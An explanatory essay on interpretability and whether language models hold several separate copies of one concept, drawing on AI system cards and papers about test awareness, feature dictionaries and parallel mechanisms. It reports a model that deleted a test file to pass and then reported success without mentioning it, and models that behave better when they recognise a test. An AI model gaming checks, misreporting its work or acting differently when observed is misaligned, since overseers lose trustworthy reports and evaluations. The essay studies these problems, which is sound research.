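Detectors for what seems to be one concept can give different results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a training episode in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a model that describes another model's activations in English. On about 10 per cent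 of tokens, the descriptions mentioned someone grading the work. An SAE found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for a grader.

Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to learn a grader feature. The model might also have represented the grader in a form that the SAE captured poorly. Or the verbalizer might have guessed, since the prompt mentioned a reward for passing the tests. Astral Codex Ten warns that verbalizers tend to guess when they lack information about what is going on.

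A model's own answers are also an unreliable guide. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether 37 open models could tell tests from real use. On some rewritten prompts, the models' own answers fell below chance, while probes on activations still had an AUROC above 0.98. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's different measures of test awareness was significant. A model that scores low on one measure may therefore score high on another, whether or not it has several copies of a concept.

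### Suppressing one copy

Editing one record of a fact can leave others unchanged, as in the earlier case of Tom and Mary's marriage. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when later researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that such models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so an edit made with one word might not affect the other.

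The same problem is more serious in Anthropic's experiments on test awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is a misleading guide to its behaviour in real use. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 7.6 per cent of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated conversations, and in most of these the model's text did not mention a test. Another 9.4 per cent of turns were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, the rate was about 0.3 per cent.

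To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in an early version of the model:

1. The researchers wrote pairs of similar prompts that differed in one respect, and subtracted the activations for one member of each pair from those for the other.
2. They did this for three contrasts: whether an agent recognises that it is in a test, whether anyone is monitoring its output, and whether it behaves differently when observed.
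3. They subtracted the resulting vectors from the model's activations at every layer. The strength was a tenth of the average size of an activation in the middle layer, roughly the most they could use before the model began to produce abnormal text.
4. As a control, they subtracted vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention.

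### What the modest change leaves open

Astral Codex Ten points out that the suppression might have removed 1 per cent of the model's test awareness or all of it. Results for an earlier model suggest that much of this awareness can remain. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a similar intervention during a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but a second model used to interpret its activations still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness.

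Those rates may be too high, because Anthropic counted a transcript as showing awareness if the interpreter found awareness at any of 50 random tokens. An interpreter with an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each token would wrongly flag about 39 per cent of transcripts.

A model's awareness of being tested may survive suppression because the model has other copies of the concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, which gave 36 "being tested" directions for each of ten models. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions built from different pairs of wordings. At a similarity of 0.37, subtracting 1 unit along one direction would lower the reading along the other by 0.37 units.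 If the model relied on a copy at right angles to Anthropic's vectors, the suppression would not directly change that copy.

The results for Opus 4.6 depended on wording in a similar way. Anthropic tried four vectors related to test awareness, and only the one contrasting "undergoing testing" with "having a conversation" had more than a small effect on behaviour in the simulated conversations.

Noël's 36 directions may not represent 36 different concepts. Each could contain the same concept mixed with traces of the wording used to find it, and Noël presents the result as a finding about the measurement method. About 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, which could reflect a single concept of being tested or something else that the prompts share.

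Several other explanations for the modest change don't involve copies:

- The suppression may have been too weak to remove even one representation, since the researchers had to stop before the model's text broke down.
- The model may behave much the same whether or not it recognises a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.
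- A large effect in a few conversations may look small on average. Mythos Preview showed no unspoken awareness in 71.3 per cent of conversations. If suppression raised misbehaviour by 3 percentage points overall, and all of the increase came from the remaining conversations, the rise in those would be about 10 points.
- Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. Anthropic suggests this for Opus 4.6. Suppressing the suspicion would then make the model easier to misuse in real conversations as well, which fits the finding that cooperation with misuse rose most.

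Researchers could look for other copies of a test-awareness representation by suppressing one direction, then running detectors built from different prompts or training a new probe on the altered activations. If test awareness was still detectable, they could suppress the direction they found too and see whether behaviour changed further. A further change would be evidence of a second representation with its own effect, but it would not show that the two belonged to clusters whose concepts can't combine.

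Developers can also make their tests harder to recognise. Astral Codex Ten calls this the definitive solution and says that Anthropic has done it. This approach works however many copies of the concept a model has. It is still needed, because the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a successor released in June 2026, reports that the model has significant awareness of being tested and graded, which it does not always put into words.

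### Features that never meet

Suppose a hospital examines a model's dictionary and finds clear features for "pregnancy" and "drug interaction". This would not guarantee that the model would warn a pregnant patient about a dangerous drug. If the two features belonged to separate clusters, the model might describe the drug accurately and discuss the pregnancy sensibly without ever giving the warning.

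The same mistake can make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a reader might see "forged invoice" and "payroll system" in the list and conclude that the model could plan a fraud. A dictionary of 10,000 features has nearly 50 million pairs, too many to test one by one, so researchers could test the pairs that matter most for a given use, starting with those where a failure to combine would do harm.

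A developer also should not treat a boundary between clusters as a safety barrier, because the model might get around it by writing out its reasoning, and further training could remove it.

### Several mechanisms for one answer

A model may not have one body of knowledge that produces all its answers, even within a single domain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that its last digit is 5, which together favour the answer 95.

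The mechanisms vary in quality. In tests of logical argument, researchers found a circuit that correctly followed an argument's form, but other mechanisms that responded to its subject matter could outweigh it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

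This makes it harder to say that a model understands something. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used such a principle or a collection of shortcuts. Asking which mechanisms produced an answer, and on which other questions they would work, may be more informative than asking whether the model understands arithmetic.

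Parallel mechanisms do not necessarily form separate clusters of concepts. The three mechanisms for addition use different methods, but all contribute to the same sum. The committee comparison also seems too strong for tasks where several processes use one concept from a shared workspace. However, parallel mechanisms are another reason suppression may fail, since the remaining mechanisms can still produce the answer.

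They also complicate what Chalmers calls reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. If one mechanism predicts the Sicilian because it is common and another because the woman's opponent dislikes it, there may be no single reason to record. A useful log would list both reasons and estimate how much each contributed.

### A proposed test for a boundary

The following proposed procedure tests whether a model can combine concepts from two domains. It uses the story of the chess player and a second version in which her brother has just got married and she seeks out whatever reminds her of him. In each version, he always played either the Sicilian or the French Defence, another common reply to the king's pawn.

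1. Locate each concept. Build detectors for the two openings and for avoiding or seeking reminders, using several wordings. Check that they work on texts that mention both chess and family.
2. Check that the model uses each concept within its own domain. Swapping "Sicilian" for "French" should change the moves it predicts in an ordinary game. Swapping "avoids reminders" for "seeks reminders" should change what it predicts the woman will do with her brother's photographs.
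3. Build inputs that require both concepts. Use many invented people and unusual pairings, put the facts in separate paragraphs and vary their order.
4. Swap one concept inside the model and check whether the answer changes in the right direction.
5. Repeat the test with pairs from a single domain. A chess version could ask which opening a player will choose when she needs only a draw, and a mourning version could ask which of two songs a widow will avoid. Match these stories to the mixed ones for length, difficulty and how common the pairing is in ordinary text.

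The score for each answer, L, is the logarithm of the ratio of the Sicilian's probability to the French's. L is positive when the model gives the Sicilian a higher probability. The table shows invented values for a model that combines the concepts and for one that only gives a higher probability to whichever opening the story mentions.

| Model | Story | Brother played the Sicilian | Brother played the French |
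|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the concepts | Funeral | −1 | 1 |
| Combines the concepts | Wedding | 1 | −1 |
| Favours the opening mentioned | Funeral | 1 | −1 |
| Favours the opening mentioned | Wedding | 1 | −1 |

For the first model, changing the brother's opening from the French to the Sicilian lowers L by 2 in the funeral story and raises it by 2 in the wedding story, so the interaction is −4. For the second model, the same change raises L by 2 in both stories, so the interaction is zero.

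The same pattern should appear when a researcher replaces "Sicilian" with "French" in the activations. The first model should become more likely to predict the Sicilian after the funeral and less likely after the wedding. A simple preference for the opening mentioned in the story could not produce these opposite effects.

When a swap fails, it may have changed the wrong copy of the concept. To check this, the researcher should replace all of the model's activations at the relevant tokens, in every layer, with those from the matching story about the other opening. If this changes the answer correctly, the model can combine the concepts, and the original swap missed part of what the model uses.

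If a model consistently got joint effects right on new mixed pairings, that would be evidence against a sealed boundary, even if it did so less often than in the single-domain stories. Suppose the model passes 80 of 100 single-domain tests and 60 of 100 mixed ones, where a model that couldn't combine the concepts would pass about 50. The 20-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But 60 passes are also more than guessing would usually produce, so these results would suggest a partial barrier at most. If the model did equally badly on both kinds of story, task difficulty would be a better explanation than a boundary.

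The case for a sealed boundary would be strong if the model could use each concept in its own domain and combine concepts within a domain, but results for mixed pairs stayed at chance across many wordings and layers. The researcher should then let the model write out its reasoning. If it passed the mixed tests only when it did so, the boundary would apply to what the model can do within its layers, and a monitor that read the written steps might detect the connection between the two concepts.
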